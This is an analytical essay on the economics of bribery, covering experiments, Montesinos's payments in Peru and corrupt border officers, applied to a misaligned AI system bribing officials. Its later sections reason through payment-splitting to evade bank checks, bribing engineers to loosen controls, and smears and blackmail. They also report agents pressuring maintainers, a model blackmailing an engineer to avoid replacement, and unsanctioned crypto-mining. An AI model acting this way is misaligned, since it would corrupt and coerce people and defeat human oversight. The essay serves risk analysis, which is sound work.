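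One peaceful remedy is to keep coming back. Suppose the group pays a bribe at the start of each month for a favour that costs the official c to grant. If she takes the money and does nothing, she saves c this month but gets no more bribes. If the bribe is exactly c, she gains nothing from future months and has no reason to deliver. The group must therefore pay more than c. If δ is the chance each month that the arrangement will continue into the next, she delivers as long as

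b ≥ c/δ.

With c = 100 and a 90% chance of continuing, the bribe has to be about 111, which costs the group about 123 to deliver. With a 50% chance, the bribe has to be 200, which costs 400 to deliver. An unarmed payer therefore does best with officials who will be useful for years, and has most trouble with a judge who will hear one case. The extra money also makes office worth more than its salary, which raises again the older worry that corruption attracts people to public office.

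The payer can also hold the money back until the official delivers, but then the official has to trust the payer, who may be just as tempted to cheat. Splitting the payment in two only divides the risk between them. Because both are guilty, each can expose the other once the deal is done, which gives both some protection. The payer's protection is weak, though, because exposing a cheat means confessing to bribery, and the payer may have more to lose.

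That leaves gratitude, which economists have studied in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) paired students at the University of Bonn for thirty rounds. In each round, one student, in the position of a firm, could pay a fee of 2 tokens and send up to 9 more to the other, in the position of an official. The official could reject the transfer or accept it and receive three times the amount. She then chose between an option that gave them 36 each and one that gave the firm 56 and herself 30. Favouring the firm cost her 6 and gained it 20, and she was free to take the money without granting the favour. The instructions did not mention bribery or officials.

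Across 18 pairs of students, firms sent 4.6 tokens a round on average, and officials granted the favour in 65% of rounds. The more a firm sent, the more often its official granted the favour, and firms sent more after a round in which the official had granted it. The most common offer was 6, which leaves both players with 48 if the official accepts it and grants the favour. Purely selfish players would not bribe. In the last round the official would keep the money and refuse the favour, so the firm would send nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

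Pairs varied widely, from one in which the firm never sent anything to one in which the official granted the favour every time. Bribes and favours both declined in the last few rounds, so some of what looked like gratitude must have been officials trying to secure the next bribe, as the calculation for repeated deals implies.

Abbink and colleagues ran two further versions of the game. In one, every favour took 3 tokens from each of the 16 other people in the session, destroying more than the pair gained. This did not change the bribes or the favours. In the other, each accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and drop out of the game. The average transfer fell to 2.9 tokens, and officials granted the favour in about 43% of rounds. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all thirty rounds faced a total risk of about 9%. Most players underestimated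 such cumulative risks when asked, but the risk of losing everything still deterred them far more than harm to strangers did.

*The effects of externalities and framing on bribery*, by Abigail Barr and Danila Serra, challenged the finding about strangers. In their game, which was played only once, people were less likely to accept bribes when the loss to others was greater. People were also less likely to offer bribes when the loss was high and the instructions described the game as petty corruption. People who meet only once have no relationship to protect, so they may be more willing to follow their conscience. If so, the repeated dealing that makes an unarmed payer's bribes effective may also make officials care less about the people they harm.

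Cheated payers may also retaliate at their own expense. According to *Corrupt Reciprocity*, players in experiments commonly spend their own money to punish someone who failed to return a gift, although game theory predicts that they would not. An official may therefore be a little afraid of an angry businessman, even one without gunmen. The stakes in all these games are small, however, and a student who keeps a stranger's tokens risks much less than a judge who cheats a company.

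### Keeping the offer secret

An official who has taken a bribe has his own reasons to keep quiet, so the danger to the payer comes from officials who refuse. In the basic model, a group without threats can approach an honest official at no cost because she just says no, but in practice she may go to the police. If each refusal leads to a report that costs the group 30, and one official refuses for every one who accepts, each favour costs 100 for the bribe and 30 for the report, so the threshold is 130. The threshold rises as fewer officials are corruptible. If only one in five would accept, each favour would bring four reports, and the threshold would be 220.

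A group that can threaten people avoids most of this cost, because it can frighten the honest officials into silence. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel showed in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that the authorities can unwittingly make this easier. In their model, a witness knows what a wrongdoer has done, and the wrongdoer can retaliate against the witness if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only when the witness talks, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the witness has talked.

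Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting is worth 20 to a judge because it clears her conscience. The authority investigates every report and opens no other investigations. The group threatens to do her harm worth slightly more than 20 if an investigation begins. She stays silent, so no investigation begins, and the group gets her silence without paying her or carrying out the threat.

Now suppose the authority investigates 80% of reported cases and 30% of unreported ones. An investigation no longer proves that she reported. Reporting raises the chance of an investigation, and so of punishment, by only 50 percentage points, so the group has to threaten harm of more than 40 to outweigh the 20. It also has to carry out the threat in the 30% of unreported cases that the authority investigates, because if it excused her in those, she could report and then blame chance. Since the group may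 have to harm her even if she keeps quiet, it may decide that the threat isn't worth making.

The remedy also burdens the authority, which has to ignore some true reports and spend money investigating people whom nobody has accused. Random audits may be a cheaper way to do the same thing. Muço (2019) argued in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that audits give whistleblowers plausible deniability and a better chance of being heard.

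When the briber can't retaliate, an authority doesn't need to hide which investigations began with a report, and it can act on every credible report. But a company can still keep an official quiet if it can get her dismissed or ruin her in court.

### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept a detailed record of his bribes, which is very rare. He made people sign receipts and filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) combines the receipts and tapes with testimony, official inquiries and press investigations to reconstruct what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

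| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. The senior judges were getting two or three times their official salaries. In 1995, a congressman's pay was about $4,500 a month, plus about the same amount for expenses.

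Montesinos could bribe politicians and judges cheaply because he could choose among them. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in the opposition and inform on their colleagues, which left 52 he did not need. If one member asked too much, he could go to another, so he paid little more than the least a member would accept. With television, however, any popular channel he had not bribed could have exposed him, so each owner could hold out for a share of what silence was worth to Montesinos.

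An unarmed payer can therefore expect to pay little when many officials could grant the same favour, and a lot when only one can. This also weakens the threat-based explanation of Tullock's puzzle. Montesinos bought a majority in Congress for a few hundred thousand dollars a month, mostly by haggling.

Some of the haggling is on record. Montesinos told an associate that he had offered a congressman "five", apparently meaning thousands of dollars, and that the man had held out for twenty a month and got it. Another member of Congress negotiated for three weeks, advised by her husband, a mayor, and got $50,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggested that Montesinos left people some profit so that they had a reason to keep dealing with him, as the calculation for repeated deals requires.

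Montesinos used nearly every peaceful way of making people keep their side of a deal. He usually paid in monthly instalments. Under his contract with the television station Channel 2, he paid $500,000 a month, and each month the station had to give him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once it had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. The contract set out what each side had promised, though no Peruvian court would have enforced it. His tapes gave him proof of everyone's guilt, including the president's. He also talked constantly of friendship, and a newspaper executive to whom he paid $1 million assured him that his own commitment came from friendship rather than money.

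There were some threats behind the payments, however. Montesinos ran death squads, though they mostly killed peasants and students, and he blackmailed people with films shot secretly in a brothel. By 1997 the government had put 73% of judges on provisional appointments and could dismiss them. In the 2006 model, a judge who could lose her post for refusing a bribe faced a punishment, so she should have accepted a smaller bribe. The judges' bribes did tend to be smaller than the politicians', but the records are too sparse to show that the risk of dismissal was the reason.

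When a subordinate suggested sending death threats to Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, Montesinos replied, "We will not be so clumsy." Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe for a veto over the channel's news. Six months after that offer, the government took away his Peruvian citizenship. This barred him from owning a television channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. The new owners signed for $3 million over six months and received about $3.1 million more for a stake in the channel.

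The $19 million and the roughly $6 million are not comparable enough to show how much a threat lowers the price of a bribe. The larger figure comes from Ivcher himself, with no mention of how long the arrangement was to last. The new owners also owed their position to Montesinos and may have accepted less for that reason. And the owners of Channel 4, who had seen what happened to Ivcher, still got $1.5 million a month.

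Punishing Ivcher caused the government political trouble even without violence. People demonstrated in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned the government, and Peru withdrew from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court took up his case. Montesinos seems to have concluded that bribery was usually less trouble than punishment.

Fear of exposure kept the people Montesinos had bribed loyal only while the bribery was secret. In September 2000 two opposition congressmen obtained a tape that his bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed him paying another congressman $15,000 to change sides. A cable channel he had never bribed showed the tape repeatedly. He warned the owners of the other channels that they would fall with him, but they broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

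### Bribed border officers

Officials of a strong state can also be corrupt, as in the United States. Customs and Border Protection, which guards the country's borders, employs about 44,000 law enforcement officers. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that close to 180 of the agency's employees were arrested, charged or convicted over corruption between October 2004 and October 2015.

That is less than half of one percent of the force, and an even smaller share of everyone who served in those eleven years. It is almost useless as an estimate of how many officers would sell a favour, because it counts only people who were caught. Nobody knows how many were offered money and refused, or accepted and got away with it. A government advisory council said in 2015 that the true level of corruption was unknown.

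The official counts disagree. The Cato Institute found 158 employees convicted or charged from 2005 to 2016 in one response to a records request, and 179 arrested between 2004 and July 2012 in another government document. Arrests that never led to charges explain some of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Comparison with other agencies is a little more informative. Jancsics, in *Law enforcement corruption along the U.S. borders*, quotes a report that CBP has far more corruption arrests per head than other federal law enforcement agencies.

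David Jancsics, of San Diego State University, studied 156 criminal cases and found that most were related to organised crime. According to NBC Los Angeles' report on his work, *SDSU Study Highlights Corruptions CBP Officers and Agents Face*, 71% of the cases involved smuggling drugs or people, and some bribes ran into millions of dollars. A single officer can let through many valuable loads, so smugglers stand to gain a lot and have a reason to keep paying. Stricter border checks may add to the temptation by making a cooperative officer more valuable.

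The recorded motives are mostly ordinary. The Texas Tribune's *Cracks in the Wall*, a collection of at least 140 cases, opens with an officer whose motive was sex, another who blamed depression and money trouble, and a third accused of accepting cash and a hot tub worth $10,000. An officer who had acted out of fear would have had good reason to tell the court, but might have feared the smugglers too much to mention threats. Three cases are also too few to show that threats were rare.

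### What an undercover test can measure

Undercover tests avoid one weakness of the border figures, because investigators who pose as bribers know exactly how many offers they made. But the share of officers who accept depends heavily on which officers they test. Suppose one officer in ten is corruptible, and suspicion falls on 60% of the corruptible officers and 10% of the others. In a force of 1,000, the suspects would be 60 corruptible officers and 90 honest ones. If investigators test only the suspects, 40% will accept, four times the share in the force as a whole. To estimate the corruptible share, they would have to pick officers at random.

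A random test will understate corruption because some corrupt officers don't trust strangers or deal only with people they have known for years. An officer who would want 100 will turn down 20, so a test with small bribes will count him as honest. Where criminals back their offers with violence, even a well-designed test would understate how often officials give in, since it would measure only the effect of money.

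## An AI system that can pay but cannot use force

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some writers on AI risk expect such a system to need human helpers, since software cannot carry a parcel or sign a permit. It could deceive people into helping, persuade them or pay them. If it bribed an official, it would, like any unarmed briber, have to offer the full price and find a way other than violence to make the official deliver and keep quiet.

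No AI system bribed an official in any of the incidents or experiments described here. Applying the 2006 model to an AI system is therefore mostly inference, and the evidence is relevant to only some of the model's quantities.

### Who expects AI systems to bribe people

A well-known version of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*. *One does not simply replace the humans*, a reply to the essay, quotes the passage. In the passage, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of what people can do, emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then "bribes/persuades some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory that can build more advanced machines.

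The payment buys a few minutes of laboratory work from someone who doesn't know what it is for. If mixing proteins is that person's ordinary job, the payment is a fee. It becomes a bribe only if the helper breaks an employer's rule, and even then the helper has little reason to feel guilty.

As its title implies, the reply questions whether an AI system could do without people so easily. If it is right, the system would need many helpers for a long time. The system would have more chances of being caught, but its helpers would also have a reason to keep their side of the deal, because more payments would follow.

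Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could organise crimes by hiring people through freelance websites. A chatbot can only talk someone into a crime, whereas an agent with access to a payment card can also offer money. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues more broadly that a misaligned system has strong reasons to manipulate people, who are often the weakest part of an organisation's security, and that AI companies are as vulnerable to disloyal insiders as most organisations. On that view, the person worth bribing may be an engineer who can loosen a control or ignore an alert. The 2006 model would apply to her as well as to a judge, since she too could take a bribe to misuse authority she holds on someone else's behalf.

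In the takeover scenario in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, one AI system might bribe AI systems at other companies to join a coup, a deal that would not involve human officials.

One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, saw plenty of research on nudging large groups but no evidence that AI can "persuade individual actors to do distinct things", though they allowed that blackmail might count. Another commenter argued that the scenario's AI system would need only to match the best human politicians. The first commenter's objection is stronger against persuasion than against bribery, because people with ordinary charm regularly bribe individuals to do distinct things, as Montesinos did in Peru.

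Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a sceptical essay on AI risk, complains that authors often assert, without much detail, that an AI system would become dominant. The complaint applies to the passages on bribery, which give no price and no reason why the helper would do what they were paid to do.

### What AI agents have paid people to do

AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026. An agent posts a task through a software interface, and people apply to do it. Krook quotes a 13 February listing in which an agent offered to pay someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a joke.

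In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 publicly visible listings on 20 February. Ninety-nine (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software instead of the ordinary web page. The median payment was $25 per worker. Some listings sought hundreds of workers, so the 303 offered 12,049 places in total. The study reports that 0.8% of these places were filled, though another of its figures implies about 2.4%.

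The count of AI employers may be too high or too low. A program can operate a web browser, so some of the other listings may have come from software. But a person can use the software channels too, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out human operators behind the agents. Their best evidence of automation is the speed of one account, which posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

The suspicious listings fell into six kinds of abuse, including opening email accounts in bulk and helping someone get past login codes. None of the six involved an offer to an official. The listing closest to a bribe offered a software engineer $60 an hour to impersonate someone in job interviews and required discretion, but its purpose was to deceive an employer rather than corrupt one.

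A person who delivers a Pepsi is selling his own time, so the cost of the act, c, is close to zero and the payment is a wage. The $25 is therefore no guide to how large a bribe a judge or a mayor would want. The website does show that an agent can find a stranger, describe a task and offer money, which are the first steps of a bribe.

### The price and the money to pay it

The table applies the running example, in which yielding costs an official 100, to a payer that cannot hurt anyone. The changes in the last three rows are invented to show how much each quantity matters.

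| Payer | Bribe | Entry threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group | 50 | 50 |
| Unarmed AI system | 100 | 100 |
| Payments four times as expensive to deliver | 100 | 400 |
| Persuasion lowers the cost of yielding to 70 | 70 | 49 |
| Even chance each month that the deal continues | 200 | 400 |

If an AI system has no means of punishing officials, the cost parameter for punishments, ρ, is so high that no threat is worth making, and its bribe has to cover the official's full cost of yielding.

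The gain at stake, π, could be very large for a system with ambitious aims. The lack of gunmen would then prevent little corruption. But the 2006 model assumes the group can always pay, and a system may not have the money for a favour it values highly. In the example, a budget of 1,000 buys ten favours for an unarmed payer and twenty for an armed group.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts money as a form of power because its owner can use it for many goals. He mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire such power, but notes that many people, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, doubt it. Krook cites one case of a system seeking resources for itself, though it falls far short of holding a fund for bribes. During training, an AI agent at the Chinese technology company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency, which the researchers said it had not been instructed to do.

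If the official can bargain, an AI system may have an advantage when she mistakes it for a businessman with a minor problem and so settles for a smaller bribe.

The cost parameter for bribes, β, depends on whether the system can hold and move money unnoticed. Krook points out that an agent can hire people on a freelance website only after its user gives it card details or a login. The user could then see the payments on a statement. The Decoder reports that RentAHuman pays in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. Paying this way might make a system less dependent on a bank or a card.

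If financial controls make bribes four times as expensive to deliver, an armed group's threshold rises only from 50 to 80, while an unarmed system's rises from 100 to 400. The controls also don't lead the unarmed system to make harsher threats. They should therefore work better against an unarmed system than against a cartel.

An AI system might reduce the cost of hiding bribes by splitting payments, since software can run many accounts without fatigue. Suppose hiding a payment of x costs x²/100, on top of the payment itself. A single payment of 100 then costs 200, while ten payments of 10 cost 110. The saving disappears if banks can link the accounts, and they routinely look for split payments.

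### Making the act feel harmless

An AI system could make it easier for an official to yield by hiding the purpose of the favour. Krook imagines an AI agent dividing a terrorist attack into legal errands, such as buying fertiliser and renting storage space. The law would treat a helper who knew about only one errand as an innocent agent, meaning someone who does not know that a criminal is using them.

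Disguising the purpose of a favour works less well on officials. A judge who throws out a case knows what she has done, but a clerk who passes on a colleague's timetable may not realise she has done anything wrong. Small favours from minor officials would be the easiest to disguise and so the cheapest to buy.

Dealing with a machine might make people more or less willing to take a bribe, though no study described here measured this. Some might find it easier to take money when no human accomplice can gossip about them. Others might feel that helping a machine against other people is worse than ordinary corruption. Many would not know they were dealing with a machine. RentAHuman's records described the poster as human in 300 of its 303 listings, including every listing that came through the software channels. The risk of being caught could rise, because a conversation with an AI system leaves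 a written record, and Krook expects courts to use such logs as evidence.

Persuasion is the part with the best evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. In the last one, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus, had a text conversation, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to the AI system Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years, and a control group chatted with an AI system about something else.

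The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or a machine. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

The earlier experiments, about political opinions, suggest why the AI system did so well. It wrote 294 words per reply, while champion debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI systems to human reply length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell them apart. An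 AI system could presumably give a hesitant official many reassurances, some of them false.

The donation experiment partly answers the sceptical reader's objection, because private conversations did get people to perform a specific act. But the act was legal, admirable and cost at most £1, and Hackenburg and colleagues call it low-stakes. An official who takes a bribe risks her career and her freedom. The experiment also measured an average effect across many strangers, while a briber may need to persuade one particular judge, whose job is largely to listen to advocates and resist their persuasion.

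If persuasion could lower an official's cost of yielding from 100 to about 70, an unarmed system would get favours for about as little money as an armed group does in the example. Nobody knows whether persuasion could have that large an effect. An effect that fades within months might be enough to obtain a single ruling, but an official paid monthly would have time to reconsider and perhaps report the offer.

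### Whether the promise is worth anything

Nobody can sue an AI system for breaking a promise, because it has no legal personality, but no court would enforce a human's bribe either. The official's main concern is whether the payer will still be there next month.

Developers can switch off an AI system, replace it with a newer version or freeze its account. If an official thinks there is an even chance that the arrangement will last another month, the system must offer her 200 instead of 100, by the earlier calculation for repeated deals. It could pay much less if it convinced her that the arrangement would last for years. If it adopted a new identity to avoid detection, it would also lose whatever reputation it had earned under the old one.

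The AI system and the official may each be unwilling to go first. Freelance websites get round this by holding the payment until the worker has finished, and RentAHuman advertises such a service. The service did not protect one researcher, either Mehta or Deshkumar, who tested the site by applying for a task that involved following an Instagram page, doing it and sending proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. In any case, a middleman who held a bribe would have to know what the favour was, and would become one more person who could report it.

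*Stuxnet, not Skynet* suggests that very advanced AI systems are likely to be better at making credible commitments to each other than to humans, though it gives no example of either kind of commitment. If they are, they would find a human official a relatively expensive partner.

An honest official who refuses a bribe from an AI system might also report it, which could lead the developer to shut the system down. That would harm the system far more than a report harms a company with good lawyers. But a system using a false name may lose only the name. Approaching honest officials could therefore be much more or much less risky for an AI system than for a human briber, depending on how easily investigators could trace the offer back to the system.

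### Punishment without violence

The analysis so far assumes that the system cannot hurt an official who refuses a bribe. This assumes more than that the system cannot use force, because Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns and legal harassment as punishments, along with violence. An AI system can write accusations and complaints for little money.

Krook cites a case from February 2026 that looks like a small punishment for refusal. After a coder rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, the agent wrote and published what the coder called a "hit piece" about him. He believed it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. This is his own account, and a person may have been more involved in the article than he could see. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a related case. In a test with some safety filters switched off, an agent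 invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the agent is not known to have offered money.

Cheap smears can greatly lower the price even if each does limited harm. Suppose a smear can do at most 30 worth of harm to an official and costs a quarter as much to deliver as punishments do in the running example (ρ = 0.25). The system would threaten the full 30 and offer a bribe of 70. Delivering the bribe costs 49 and the one smear per favour costs about 2, so the threshold is about 51, almost the same as for a group with gunmen.

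A threat of 30 has the same effect on the bribe as an argument that takes 30 off the cost of yielding, but the system has to carry out the threat when an official refuses. A smear takes so few resources that carrying out the threat is worthwhile even with few officials left to impress, so the threat should be easier to believe. However, smears may become less effective if the public gets used to machines producing them.

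Exposing a true secret could do more damage. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites a test by Anthropic in which its model Claude 4 Opus tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios to avoid being replaced. The model already had something to use against the engineer in these scenarios, so the test does not show how often a system would look for such material, or whether real people would give in.

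An official who takes one bribe gives the system a secret of this kind. Suppose exposure would cost her 80. The system could then offer only 20 for a second favour, since 100 − 80 = 20. Exposing her is less risky for the system than for a human briber, because the law cannot prosecute an AI system, although its owner might shut it down. But if she foresees the second demand, she will want 180 for the first favour to make up for the 80 she will lose on the second. The two favours then cost 200 together, the same as without blackmail. The system gains only from officials who don't foresee the second demand, or who wrongly expect to deal with the system only once.

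### Hired and borrowed force

The assumption that an AI system cannot use force is also weaker than it looks, because a system that can pay an official can pay a gunman. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent hires people to rent a van and give its user firearms training for a bank robbery, and they may not learn what the lessons are for. People hired to attack an official would have to know what they were being paid to do. The system would have to offer each of them enough to agree, and any of them could then take the money and do nothing, or go to the police. The system could not punish them for this, just as it cannot punish officials.

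An alliance with an armed group would avoid some of these problems. A cartel already has gunmen and a reputation for using them. The AI system could contribute money or information, such as which official is in debt or who is hearing a case. The official would then face a payer backed by force, and the threshold would fall back to 50. But the cartel could keep the system's money, or use the official for its own purposes once she had given in.

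*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for advanced AI, uses Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to argue that a small force can take over a large society. With a few hundred Spaniards, Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa and exploited a civil war among people already weakened by disease. His success suggests that a newcomer can gain power by siding with one party to a conflict. But Pizarro arrived with soldiers, so he was a useful ally and dangerous to cheat. An AI system with only money would first have to win over someone with weapons, and would have little protection if that person kept the money.
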